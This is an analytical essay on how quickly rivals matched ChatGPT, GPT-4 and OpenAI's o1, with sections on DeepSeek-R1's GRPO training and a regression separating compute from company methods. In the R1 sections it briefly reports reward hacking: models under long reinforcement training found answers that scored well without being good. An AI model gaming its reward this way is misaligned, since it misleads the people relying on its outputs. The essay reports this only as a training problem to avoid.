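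ChatGPT grew faster than OpenAI expected. Employees had a betting pool on the number of users in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to a press account quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2023). ChatGPT reached a million users within five days and, by the count in Thompson (2022), *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT*, 100 million within two months.

Human feedback probably contributed to ChatGPT's success. Two weeks before ChatGPT's release, Meta had withdrawn Galactica, a model for scientific text, after users complained that it made things up. The New York Times' *The Secret Ingredient of ChatGPT Is Human Advice* attributes the difference in reception to OpenAI's use of human feedback. But the two products also differed in purpose and underlying model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of human feedback.

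Three rivals launched assistants within eight days of each other in March 2023. Anthropic released Claude on 14 March (Willison 2026), Baidu presented Ernie Bot in China on 16 March, and Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March. Bard performed poorly at first, running on a small version of LaMDA, and Google moved it to a better model in May. On 18 July, Meta released Llama 2-Chat, which it had trained with RLHF, and let anyone who accepted its licence download the parameters. In Meta's own test, raters preferred the largest version to ChatGPT on 36 percent of prompts and judged the two equal on another 31.5 percent.

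OpenAI therefore had about three and a half months between ChatGPT's release and the first comparable product from another company, and under eight months before an open-weight one. The first interval reflects Anthropic's choices more than any technical difficulty. In a podcast interview reported by NDTV in February 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic waited until somebody else had started the race and then released its own model. He thought his company had "probably" lost the lead in consumer AI because of the delay.

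### Alpaca, Vicuna and the imitation study

Some followers skipped human feedback and trained on the answers of OpenAI's models. In March 2023, Stanford researchers released Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama model that they had fine-tuned on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. They spent less than $600. Later that month, researchers from several universities released Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter Llama fine-tuned on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. They estimated that it had 90 percent of ChatGPT's quality. If copies like these were as good as that estimate suggested, no company could expect to keep a lead for long.

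Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by fine-tuning models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters to imitate ChatGPT. They used up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that people had shared online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitations with ChatGPT on 255 prompts without knowing which model wrote each answer. They rated about 70 percent of the best imitation's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

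Tests with definite right answers gave a very different result. On general knowledge, factual questions and programming, broad imitation brought no improvement and sometimes made the models worse. The scores on Natural Questions, a test of facts, show how the outcome depended on the training data:

| Model | Before imitation | After broad imitation | After imitation on similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
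| Llama, 7 billion parameters | 17% | 10% | 22% |
| Llama, 13 billion parameters | 20% | 15% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, for comparison | 31% | | |

The imitations had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original Llama did so 13 percent of the time and the most heavily trained imitation 81 percent, almost as often as ChatGPT did when it answered again. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57 to 98 percent. When asked how two reinforcement learning methods differ, the best imitation gave a neat overview, a list and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but its explanation was completely wrong. Crowd workers without specialist knowledge could easily miss such errors. Gudibande and colleagues had also left out programming prompts because these raters could not judge the answers reliably. GPT-4, the judge behind Vicuna's 90 percent figure, rated the imitations highly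 too.

A larger base model helped much more than extra imitation data. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a company can protect an advantage by training a better base model, but that a rival with an equally good base model can easily copy how the company's assistant chats. Narrow copying could work even with a weaker base model, since 6,000 examples of similar questions closed about two thirds of the larger model's gap to ChatGPT (last column of the table).

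Their experiments covered only small models and simple imitation, so they don't show what distillation on a much larger scale could achieve. The team thought that copying ChatGPT broadly would take far more varied data, perhaps on the scale of the original training.

### GPT-4 as the longer lead

OpenAI finished training a much better base model, GPT-4, in August 2022, three months before it released ChatGPT. It released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, the same day that Anthropic released Claude. GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent on the multiple-choice test MMLU, against 70.0 for GPT-3.5. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, training data or training compute. The research group Epoch AI later estimated the compute at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than 60 times GPT-3's.

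Rivals that had matched ChatGPT within months needed longer to match GPT-4:

| Model | Developer | Date | Time after GPT-4's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | Google | Announced 6 December 2023, available 8 February 2024 | 9 months to announcement, 11 to release |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 4 March 2024 | Almost 12 months |
| Llama 3.1 405B (open-weight) | Meta | 23 July 2024 | 16 months |

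The nine-month figure for Google is debatable. Gemini Ultra scored 90.0 percent on MMLU to GPT-4's 87.3 when both used a method that drew on 32 attempts at each question, but with the usual method it scored 83.7 and still trailed GPT-4. Claude 3 more clearly matched GPT-4. Perrigo describes it as the most capable AI system available to the public at its release, by some measures. Llama 3.1 405B, which scored 87.3 on MMLU with the usual method, was the first open-weight model that clearly reached GPT-4's level across a wide range of tests.

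OpenAI finished training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, so its lead over each follower is longer if counted from the end of training. By that count, Google's announcement came 16 months later, Claude 3 almost 19 and Llama 3.1 about 23. These figures exaggerate how far behind the followers were, because the followers also finished training their models some time before showing them. But the figures compare the followers only with the original GPT-4 of March 2023. OpenAI released a better version, GPT-4 Turbo, in November 2023, so a company that matched the original had not necessarily caught up with OpenAI.

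The contrast with ChatGPT fits what Gudibande and colleagues found. Anthropic, Google and Meta all knew how to turn a base model into an assistant by early 2023. To match GPT-4, they also had to train a base model with far more compute than they had used before, without a published recipe. Three companies still did it within a year and a half, and one of them released its model's parameters.

### ChatGPT's hold on users

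ChatGPT's users stayed much longer than OpenAI's technical lead lasted. In June 2026, Hale (2026), in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, reported that it no longer had a majority of the market. That was more than three years after Claude and Bard came out. The Russian news site behind Monavista Daily's *ChatGPT потерял половину рынка из-за Gemini и Claude* (2026) gave these estimates from the analytics company Sensor Tower:

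| Assistant | Market share | Active users |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 46.4% | 1.1 billion |
| Gemini (formerly Bard) | 27.7% | 662 million |
| Claude | 10.3% | 245 million |

The shares are proportional to the numbers of users, so a person who uses two assistants apparently counts twice. ChatGPT was further ahead by usage. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) gives an estimate of about 61 billion ChatGPT sessions in September 2026, out of 76 billion web and app sessions across six chatbots. Both estimates could be right if many people have tried a rival but use ChatGPT far more often. Neither measures how much businesses use models through their own software.

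OpenAI lost market share while gaining users, because its rivals grew faster. ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an interview with an OpenAI product manager, reports that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by early November 2026, 200 million more than two months earlier. It had passed a billion in less than four years, while Facebook took eight and a half, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*.

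Local takeoff requires a technical lead, which a company can lose while still leading the market, because people may keep using a familiar product. Claude 3 outperformed GPT-4 on some measures in March 2024, yet more than two years later Claude had less than a quarter as many users as ChatGPT. A large customer base can still help a company stay ahead technically, since subscriptions pay for compute and users' prompts can become training data, as they did for InstructGPT. But these advantages did not stop Google and Anthropic from matching GPT-4 within about a year, when ChatGPT was even more dominant than it was in 2026.

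## OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, 2024 to 2025

A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to work through a problem in many intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI presented o1, the first prominent example, on 12 September 2024 and disclosed almost nothing about how it trained the model. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which scored about as well as o1 in mathematics and competitive programming, and published its trained parameters and a description of its method. The creators of AlexNet and the transformer had wanted others to use their work, so o1 is a better test of how long a company can keep an advance to itself.

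### What OpenAI showed

Researchers had known since 2022 that language models solve more problems when they first write out their steps in a *chain of thought*. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make o1 better at producing such chains. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), includes two charts of o1's accuracy on a mathematics contest against compute. Accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning, and also rose when the trained model spent longer thinking about each problem. Both charts use a logarithmic scale for compute, so each further gain required multiplying the compute used.

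The contest was the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), 15 hard problems for strong high-school students. OpenAI also tested o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on problems from the programming site Codeforces, which rates contestants much as chess players are rated:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
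| MATH (contest problems) | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| Codeforces rating | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% |

GPT-4o was OpenAI's best general model at the time. Customers could use only o1-preview in September, and OpenAI released the full o1 in December.

o1's score rose further, to 83 percent, when it answered every AIME problem 64 times and gave its most common answer. The same method raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3 to 13.4 percent, so the extra thinking was useful mainly because OpenAI had trained o1 to do it.

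The gains were uneven, and the method worked best on problems with a definite answer. OpenAI's human raters strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for coding, mathematics and data analysis, but not for some writing tasks. ARC Prize, which runs a contest of abstract visual puzzles, found that o1 scored only modestly on them.

### What OpenAI kept back, and for how long

OpenAI did not publish o1's training algorithm, data or compute. It also hid the model's raw chain of thought and showed users a summary written by the model. Its reasons for hiding the chain of thought included user experience, a plan to monitor the hidden reasoning for signs of manipulation, and "competitive advantage". A rival with the full chains could have trained its own model to imitate them.

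But OpenAI did reveal that reinforcement learning on chains of thought worked, and that it kept working with more compute, which was a strong hint for specialists. On the day of the announcement, the mathematician Floris van Doorn (2024) started an online discussion about it, and Jason Rute, who works on automated theorem proving, replied that the approach was "very reminiscent" of what already worked in his field.

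The internal lead is harder to date. In November 2023 Reuters reported that some OpenAI employees saw a project called Q* as a possible breakthrough, although it could do mathematics only at a grade-school level. In July 2024 it reported that the project was now called Strawberry, the code name for the work that became o1. Three members of that project discuss their "ah-ha moments" in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*.

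If Q* was an early form of o1, OpenAI had some version of the idea working about ten months before it showed anything publicly, and about fourteen months before R1. But a system that solves grade-school problems is much weaker than one that solves most of the AIME, so OpenAI probably had a model as strong as o1 for much less time.

### The first followers

| Model | Developer | Date | Time after o1's announcement | AIME 2024 |
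|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 20 November 2024 | 10 weeks | 52.5% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 28 November 2024 | 11 weeks | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 19 December 2024 | 14 weeks | 73.3% (version of 21 January 2025) |
| Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot AI | 20 January 2025 | Just over 4 months | 77.5% |
| R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | Just over 4 months | 79.8% |

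Two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba, beat o1-preview's AIME score within eleven weeks, and anyone could download Alibaba's model. These early versions did well on a narrower range of tasks than o1-preview. For example, DeepSeek's R1-Lite-Preview scored 58.5 percent on GPQA Diamond, compared with 73.3 percent for o1-preview. No other company matched the AIME score of 74.4 percent that OpenAI had announced for the full o1 until 20 January 2025, when two did.

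Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, also described how it had trained its model. Like DeepSeek, it rewarded correct final answers and didn't use a search through possible steps or a second model to grade each step, two techniques that many researchers suspected were behind o1. The similarity of the two companies' methods suggests that any well-equipped laboratory could have implemented the central idea once OpenAI had shown that it worked.

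DeepSeek had a head start on one component, the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1, which it published in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1. Mark Chen, a research leader at OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. Because OpenAI has never published its method, outsiders can confirm that R1 matched o1's performance but not that DeepSeek replicated the method.

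### R1-Zero and group-relative policy optimization

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, to see how far reinforcement learning could go by itself. The researchers started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model trained only to predict text, and gave it problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic. They told it to write its reasoning before its answer, with tags to separate the two, but did not tell it how to reason.

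A program then graded the results. For a mathematics problem, it compared the final answer with the known one, and for a programming problem, it ran the code on test cases. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The model also earned a separate reward for using the tags properly. Unlike RLHF, this method needs no human judgements or reward model. Guo and colleagues avoided reward models because a language model under long training tends to find answers that score well without being good, which is called *reward hacking*. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, mathematics and code suit this kind of training because a program can verify the answer.

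The algorithm is called *group-relative policy optimization* (GRPO). For each problem, the model writes a group of G answers. GRPO compares each answer's reward r with the rewards of the rest of the group to get its *advantage* A:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here "std" is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. If each correct answer earns a reward of 1 and each wrong one earns 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25/0.433, or −0.58. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

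A correct answer counts for more when it is rare. If only one of the eight answers is correct, its advantage is 2.65, but if seven are correct, each has an advantage of only 0.38. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Training therefore needs problems that the model solves sometimes but not always.

The model's parameters change so as to raise the average, over the group, of

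min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − βD

The ratio ρ_i is the updated model's probability of writing answer i, divided by the probability before the update. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε to limit how much any single answer changes the model. If ε were 0.2, making a correct answer more than 1.2 times as likely would bring no further gain in the objective. For R1, DeepSeek set ε at 10, which raises that limit to eleven times. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, like the penalty in RLHF. Its weight, β, was only 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference copy every 400 steps, so the model could move a long way from where it began.

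The usual alternative, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, is *proximal policy optimization* (PPO). It trains a second network, often about as large as the model, to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer. That is difficult when later reasoning may correct an earlier mistake. GRPO replaces the second network with the group's average reward. With its usual settings, PPO did much worse than GRPO in DeepSeek's comparison on mathematics problems, but it did nearly as well after careful tuning. GRPO made the training simpler and less computationally demanding, but was probably not essential.

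R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, writing 16 answers to each of 32 problems at every step. Its AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, above the figure OpenAI had announced for o1. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Words such as "mistake", "check" and "however" became five to seven times as frequent. The word "wait", which R1-Zero wrote when it went back over earlier reasoning, was almost absent early in training and became common after step 8,000.

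DeepSeek had not taught the model to do this, but a Singapore team that later studied the method found that V3-Base sometimes questioned its own steps before any reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning seems to have strengthened a habit that the base model already had. V3-Base may have picked it up from the web pages in its training data, which included many answers written by OpenAI's models and a great deal of worked mathematics.

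DeepSeek also reported that it had tried and abandoned a search through possible reasoning steps, modelled on AlphaGo, and a reward model that graded individual steps. Early attempts at reinforcement learning with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters did not meaningfully improve results on the AIME, because the models began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. The method started to work well at 32 billion parameters.

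### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was an awkward product. It mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, was hard to read and followed instructions poorly. DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model in four further stages, and Guo and colleagues tested the model after each one:

| Model | What DeepSeek did | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 1,444 | 46.6% |
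| After stage 1 | Fine-tuned V3-Base on thousands of readable chains of thought | 59.0% | 1,534 | 71.7% |
| After stage 2 | Reinforcement learning on checkable problems, with a reward for keeping to one language | 74.0% | 1,687 | 72.0% |
| After stage 3 | Fine-tuned V3-Base on about 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 1,746 | 78.1% |
| R1, after stage 4 | Reinforcement learning on checkable problems and human preferences | 79.8% | 2,029 | 83.3% |

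The readable chains in stage 1 came mostly from R1-Zero. DeepSeek kept those that reached the right answer, then had human annotators and another model rewrite them more clearly. For stage 3, the model from stage 2 answered each problem in a large set several times, and DeepSeek kept about 600,000 correct solutions. It added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation.

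In stage 4, DeepSeek brought back reward models because no program can check whether an essay is good. It used them only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, since training with them longer led to reward hacking. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) similarly explains that the stages come in this order because preference rewards become usable only after the earlier stages have made the model's reasoning robust.

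The central idea produced most of the gain in mathematics, but R1-Zero's programming rating of 1,444 was far below o1's. R1 matched o1 in programming only after later stages that involved a lot of work on data and rewards. There is support here for both sides of the old argument, because one simple method produced a sudden jump but it took a long series of refinements to turn that method into a competitive product.

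### R1 against o1

Guo and colleagues compared R1 with the version of o1 that OpenAI released on 17 December 2024:

| Test | What it measures | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Contest mathematics | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| AIME 2025 | Contest mathematics, newer problems | 80% | 75% |
| MATH-500 | Contest mathematics, easier | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| Codeforces rating | Competitive programming | 2,061 | 2,029 |
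| LiveCodeBench | Recent programming problems | 63.4% | 65.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| Aider Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 91.8% | 90.8% |
| SimpleQA | Obscure facts | 47.0% | 30.1% |

R1 matched o1 in contest mathematics and competitive programming. But it was slightly behind on AIME 2025, which is the better test of mathematics because neither company could have trained on those problems. It trailed more clearly in science and code editing, and by 17 points in recalling obscure facts. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems does little for factual recall, which depends mostly on the base model.

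DeepSeek could not easily use o1 from mainland China, so it took most of o1's scores from OpenAI's reports, and the test conditions may have differed. Users' votes were consistent with the scores. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous answers, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model on 24 January 2025, after the rankings were adjusted for length and formatting.

A broader comparison is less favourable to R1. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On it, o1-preview scores 135.8, R1 139.7 and the December version of o1 142.7. R1 was therefore a little over halfway from o1-preview to the December o1. The first model from another company to score above the December o1 was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at the end of March 2025, six and a half months after OpenAI's September announcement and three and a half after the December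 release.

### What $294,000 paid for

DeepSeek disclosed the cost of R1 in a later version of its paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025 as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The training ran on 512 Nvidia H800 chips and took 147,000 GPU-hours: 101,000 for R1-Zero, 5,000 to create training examples and 41,000 for R1. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, this comes to $294,000.

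The figure covers only the reasoning stages. DeepSeek had already spent about $5.6 million, by its own estimate, on the final training run for V3, the model on which R1 was built. Neither amount includes salaries, the purchase of the chips, the abandoned experiments with tree search and step grading, or the trials on a 30-billion-parameter model that led DeepSeek to go ahead. Discovering that a method works can cost many times as much as a single training run that uses it.

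Even so, the low cost of the new training stages explains much of why o1's lead ended so quickly. They cost about a twentieth as much as the final run for the base model, and a company that already had a strong base model could add them for less than the salaries of the people doing the work.

### Amodei's cost curve

In January 2025, R1's popularity set off a sharp fall in the share prices of American chip companies. Nvidia's fell by about 17 percent as investors questioned whether AI still needed so many chips. At the end of the month, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that R1 was roughly what anyone following the trends should have expected.

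He began with V3, which he considered the real innovation. He estimated that the cost of training a model of given quality was falling about fourfold a year. American companies had trained comparable models about a year earlier, so on the normal trend a model of the same quality would cost a third to a quarter as much by January 2025. V3 was also somewhat worse than those models, which he counted as a further factor of two. A model that cost about an eighth as much as its American predecessors would therefore be on trend, and he thought DeepSeek had done no better than that.

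R1 interested him less. Reinforcement learning on chains of thought was so new that every company was still spending little on it, and raising that spending from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. So for a while, several companies with good base models could produce similar results. He called this a "crossover point" and predicted that it would soon pass, as the leading companies raised spending on this kind of training to hundreds of millions of dollars and more.

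Amodei had an interest in the outcome, since he ran a competitor and his essay argued for tighter controls on chip exports to China. *Anthropic CEO*, a rejoinder posted on Hugging Face, disputed one of his comparisons. He had described DeepSeek's V3 as close to American models from seven to ten months earlier, and cited Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as still clearly ahead in coding. The rejoinder replied that the version of Sonnet with that advantage was an update from October 2024. Epoch AI's index supports the objection. V3 has 133.1 points, against 130.0 for the original Sonnet of June 2024 and 134.3 for the update, so in overall capability V3 was close behind a model released two months before it.

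The main argument about R1 does not depend on that comparison. DeepSeek's own figures support Amodei's claim that the reasoning stage was cheap, and the other models of late 2024 and January 2025 support his claim that several companies could do it. R1 was easy to build partly because OpenAI had announced its discovery before anyone had scaled it up. If Amodei is right, o1's short lead is weaker evidence about later advances of the same kind, which might need far more compute.

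By the time R1 matched o1, o1 was no longer OpenAI's best model. On 20 December 2024, a month before R1's release, OpenAI announced o3, which scored 96.7 percent on AIME 2024 and 87.7 percent on GPQA Diamond and reached a Codeforces rating of 2,727. R1's figures were 79.8 percent, 71.5 percent and 2,029. The public could not use o3 until April 2025, and OpenAI obtained some of o3's best results by letting the model run for a very long time.

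R1 is also limited evidence about followers in general, because a team without a base model comparable to DeepSeek's V3 could not have repeated the result from DeepSeek's paper. Whether V3 owed some of its strength to OpenAI is disputed. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) mentions reports that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

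### What smaller groups could rebuild

Within days of R1's release, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, reproduced R1-Zero's behaviour on a small scale in a project called TinyZero. For less than $30, the group trained a model with 3 billion parameters on a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model learned to try a combination, check it and try again, while a model with half a billion parameters only guessed. TinyZero confirmed that the basic mechanism worked, but its model had learned only one game and could not solve AIME problems.

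A larger attempt showed that DeepSeek's description left out important details. In March 2025 researchers from ByteDance and Tsinghua University applied plain GRPO to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek had reached 47 percent on AIME 2024 with the same base model, but the new team at first reached only 30. After several changes to the algorithm, the team reached 50 percent in half as many training steps as DeepSeek, and it released its code and data. One change was to discard groups of answers that were all correct or all wrong, since they provide no training signal for GRPO. The improved method, DAPO, is one of many that Raschka (2025), in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, credits with making such training more stable.

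Training a smaller model on R1's answers worked better than repeating R1's reinforcement learning on it. DeepSeek fine-tuned the same Qwen2.5-32B on the 800,000 examples from stage 3, with no reinforcement learning. The model scored 72.6 percent on AIME 2024, 26 points more than it reached when trained with reinforcement learning instead. A model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 28.9 percent this way, three times GPT-4o's score. Hugging Face started the Open-R1 project to rebuild the data and code that DeepSeek had not released. By May 2025 the project had matched DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model, also by training on R1's outputs.

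Small groups reproduced the mechanism within days and a mid-sized version of the reinforcement learning within two months, and they made useful small models by distillation. They did not rebuild the full 671-billion-parameter R1 from scratch. They had little reason to, since anyone could download it, and few of them could have afforded to train the base model.

Raschka reported that essentially every major developer had released a reasoning model by the end of 2025. OpenAI would not explain its method, so much of the field learned it from DeepSeek. Huan Sun, a computer scientist at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that almost all of that year's research on reinforcement learning in language models might owe something to R1.

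### How large the advance was

Epoch AI's index suggests that reasoning training was a large advance as well as a quickly copied one. The cleanest comparison is between DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which share a base model. R1 scores 6.6 points higher. The best models without reasoning training had been gaining about 6 points a year, so R1's additional training was worth about a year of earlier progress. The estimate is rough because the 90 percent interval for V3's score alone spans seven points. It may also be too low, because DeepSeek had trained V3 partly on the outputs of an early R1 model.

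The change in the pace of progress was larger. After o1's announcement, the frontier of the index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. Epoch AI's two trend lines are almost 5 points apart in September 2024, which is about nine months of progress at the old rate. They are 8 points apart by the end of February 2025, when the older line ends.

Reasoning training explains only part of the difference. Epoch AI counts every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so the faster trend also reflects better base models and much higher spending. Companies had largely stopped building frontier models without reasoning training, so nobody knows how fast those would have improved. The older trend is also based on only ten models. But progress sped up around the time reasoning models appeared, and the comparison between V3 and R1 shows a large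 gain that other improvements cannot explain.

Amodei, an industry insider, wrote in his essay that every leading company regularly finds ways to get the same result with less compute, often by a factor of about 1.2, sometimes by about 2, and "every once in a while" by about 10. These factors multiply, so one tenfold gain equals between twelve and thirteen of the small ones. Whether a few large advances account for most of the progress therefore depends on whether a company finds more than a dozen small ones for every large one, and he did not give those numbers. He treated reasoning training as a still rarer advance, a new kind of scaling added to the old.

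At the pace that followed o1, four months of progress amounted to almost 5 points on the index, compared with 2 at the old rate. OpenAI's lead in reasoning models was short, but each month of it represented more than twice as much progress as a month's lead had in 2023.

Reasoning training was therefore a lumpy innovation, but it gave OpenAI only a brief lead of about four months in mathematics and programming, and up to six and a half months across a wider range of tests. OpenAI kept the method secret, but rivals still replicated it quickly because they learned from the announcement what to try and the first version was cheap to build. The case is evidence against the idea that one project could keep such a discovery to itself for years. It is weaker evidence that followers can catch up with the leader, since OpenAI had shown o3 before R1 matched o1.

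## Secret methods, computing power and copied outputs as sources of a lead

OpenAI kept o1's method secret and still lost its lead in mathematics and programming within about four months. But a method is only one of the advantages a leading company has over its followers. Helen Toner lists four such advantages in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). She heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.

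| What the leader has | How others can get it |
|---|---|
| Trained parameters | Download them if the owner publishes them, or steal a file of probably several terabytes |
| Algorithmic secrets, such as network designs and training recipes | Read papers, hire staff or hack internal messages |
| Training data | Collect similar data, break into a supplier or distil the leader's model |
| Computing hardware | Buy or rent chips, where export rules allow it |

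Algorithmic secrets are hard to contain because one may fit in a single sentence and researchers carry them from job to job. In 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal message channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 a court convicted Linwei Ding, who had taken confidential files from Google, many of them about its AI chips. Two weeks before Toner testified, hackers seized four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American laboratories.

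One leak could end a lead that comes mainly from secret methods, but if the lead comes from computing power, a follower could know everything the leader knows and still be unable to catch up.

### A regression on 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the two. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the multiple-choice test MMLU. They then fitted this equation:

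ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the model's score, corrected for guessing, and c is its training compute. The left side is the *log-odds* of the score, which is 0 at 50 percent and rises without limit as the score approaches 100. The constant β₀ sets the starting level, and the next term is the effect of compute. The term δ depends only on which of three periods the model came out in, so it captures progress that all developers shared. The term ν depends on which company built the model, and measures that company's "secret sauce". The term ε is the remainder, which is specific to the model.

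The estimate of β was 0.79, so ten times as much compute raises the log-odds by 0.79. That would take a model from 50 percent to 69. The other terms convert into compute-equivalent gains by the same rate: a shift of δ is worth 10^(δ/β) times as much compute. For models from the last period, δ was 0.692 higher than for models from the first, which gives 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5. The main results look like this when expressed as multiples of compute:

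| Comparison | Factor |
|---|---|
| Compute of the best model, last period against first | About 5,000 |
| Most efficient developer against small developers | 61 |
| Efficient model (90th percentile) against inefficient one (10th), after allowing for developer and period | 41 |
| Shared progress, last period against first | 7.5 |

Secret methods therefore exist, at least in the sense that some companies regularly get more out of their compute than others. Microsoft and Nvidia, whose models in the data were mostly small, were estimated to be about 60 times as efficient as small developers, and DeepSeek only 2.3 times. Efficiency varied nearly as much among models from the same company as it did among companies. Since a company's own models differ 41-fold in efficiency, its advantage can't come from a method that works every time.

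At the frontier, by contrast, Mertens and colleagues found that compute mattered most. They compared the top-scoring model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with that of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The corrected score rose from 30.2 to 84.6 percent, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. Growth in compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and differences between the two companies 0.3. The model-specific term subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 did worse than its compute would predict. By their estimate, compute accounted for 77 percent of Llama 2's performance and 88 percent of GPT-4.5's, which they summarise as 80 to 90 percent.

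Those percentages apply only to the best models. Across all 809 models, compute explained 32 percent of the variation in scores and the company explained 14 to 18 percent, while 47 percent was unexplained.

Methods mattered most for models well below the frontier. At the start of 2023, the smallest model from a major developer that could score 15 percent needed about 10^23.1 FLOP. Later, the smallest such model needed about 10^21.4 FLOP, roughly 50 times less. Shared progress and company effects contributed about equally to this drop.

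### Problems with counting compute

The frontier result depends heavily on two models, Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, and the training compute for GPT-4.5 is a guess. OpenAI has not disclosed that model's size or training data, so the regression uses a website's estimate of 10^27.6 FLOP, about 200 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. If the true figure were a tenth as large, the contribution of compute would fall from 2.9 to about 2.1. Llama 2 is also an odd starting point, since GPT-4 came out four months earlier and was far more capable.

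Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the estimated figures, and compute remained the largest factor. The best model in that version is DeepSeek's V3, at 10^25.8 FLOP. The team calculated compute as 6 × parameters × tokens, the formula that gives GPT-3's compute correctly. But V3 is a *mixture of experts*, a model divided into parts of which only a few process any one token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each one. The formula gives 10^25.8 only if all 671 billion parameters are counted. With 37 billion, it gives about 10^24.5, an eighteenth as much.

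On the corrected figure, DeepSeek used only about four times as much compute as Meta had used for Llama 2. At the regression's rate, that explains about 0.5 of V3's gain of 1.8 in log-odds, and better methods and data would have to explain the rest. This is only a rough check, because refitting the whole equation with corrected figures might also change the rate. But it suggests that 80 to 90 percent is too high, and that DeepSeek was more efficient than the study makes it look.

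The formula also leaves out the compute used to train any *teacher*, a model whose outputs serve as training material. The 50-fold saving at 15 percent ends with Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down its own 15-billion-parameter model and retraining the result on 94 billion tokens, with the larger model as teacher. Training the larger model on 8 trillion tokens had taken about 300 times the compute counted for Minitron, so a company without that model could not repeat the saving.

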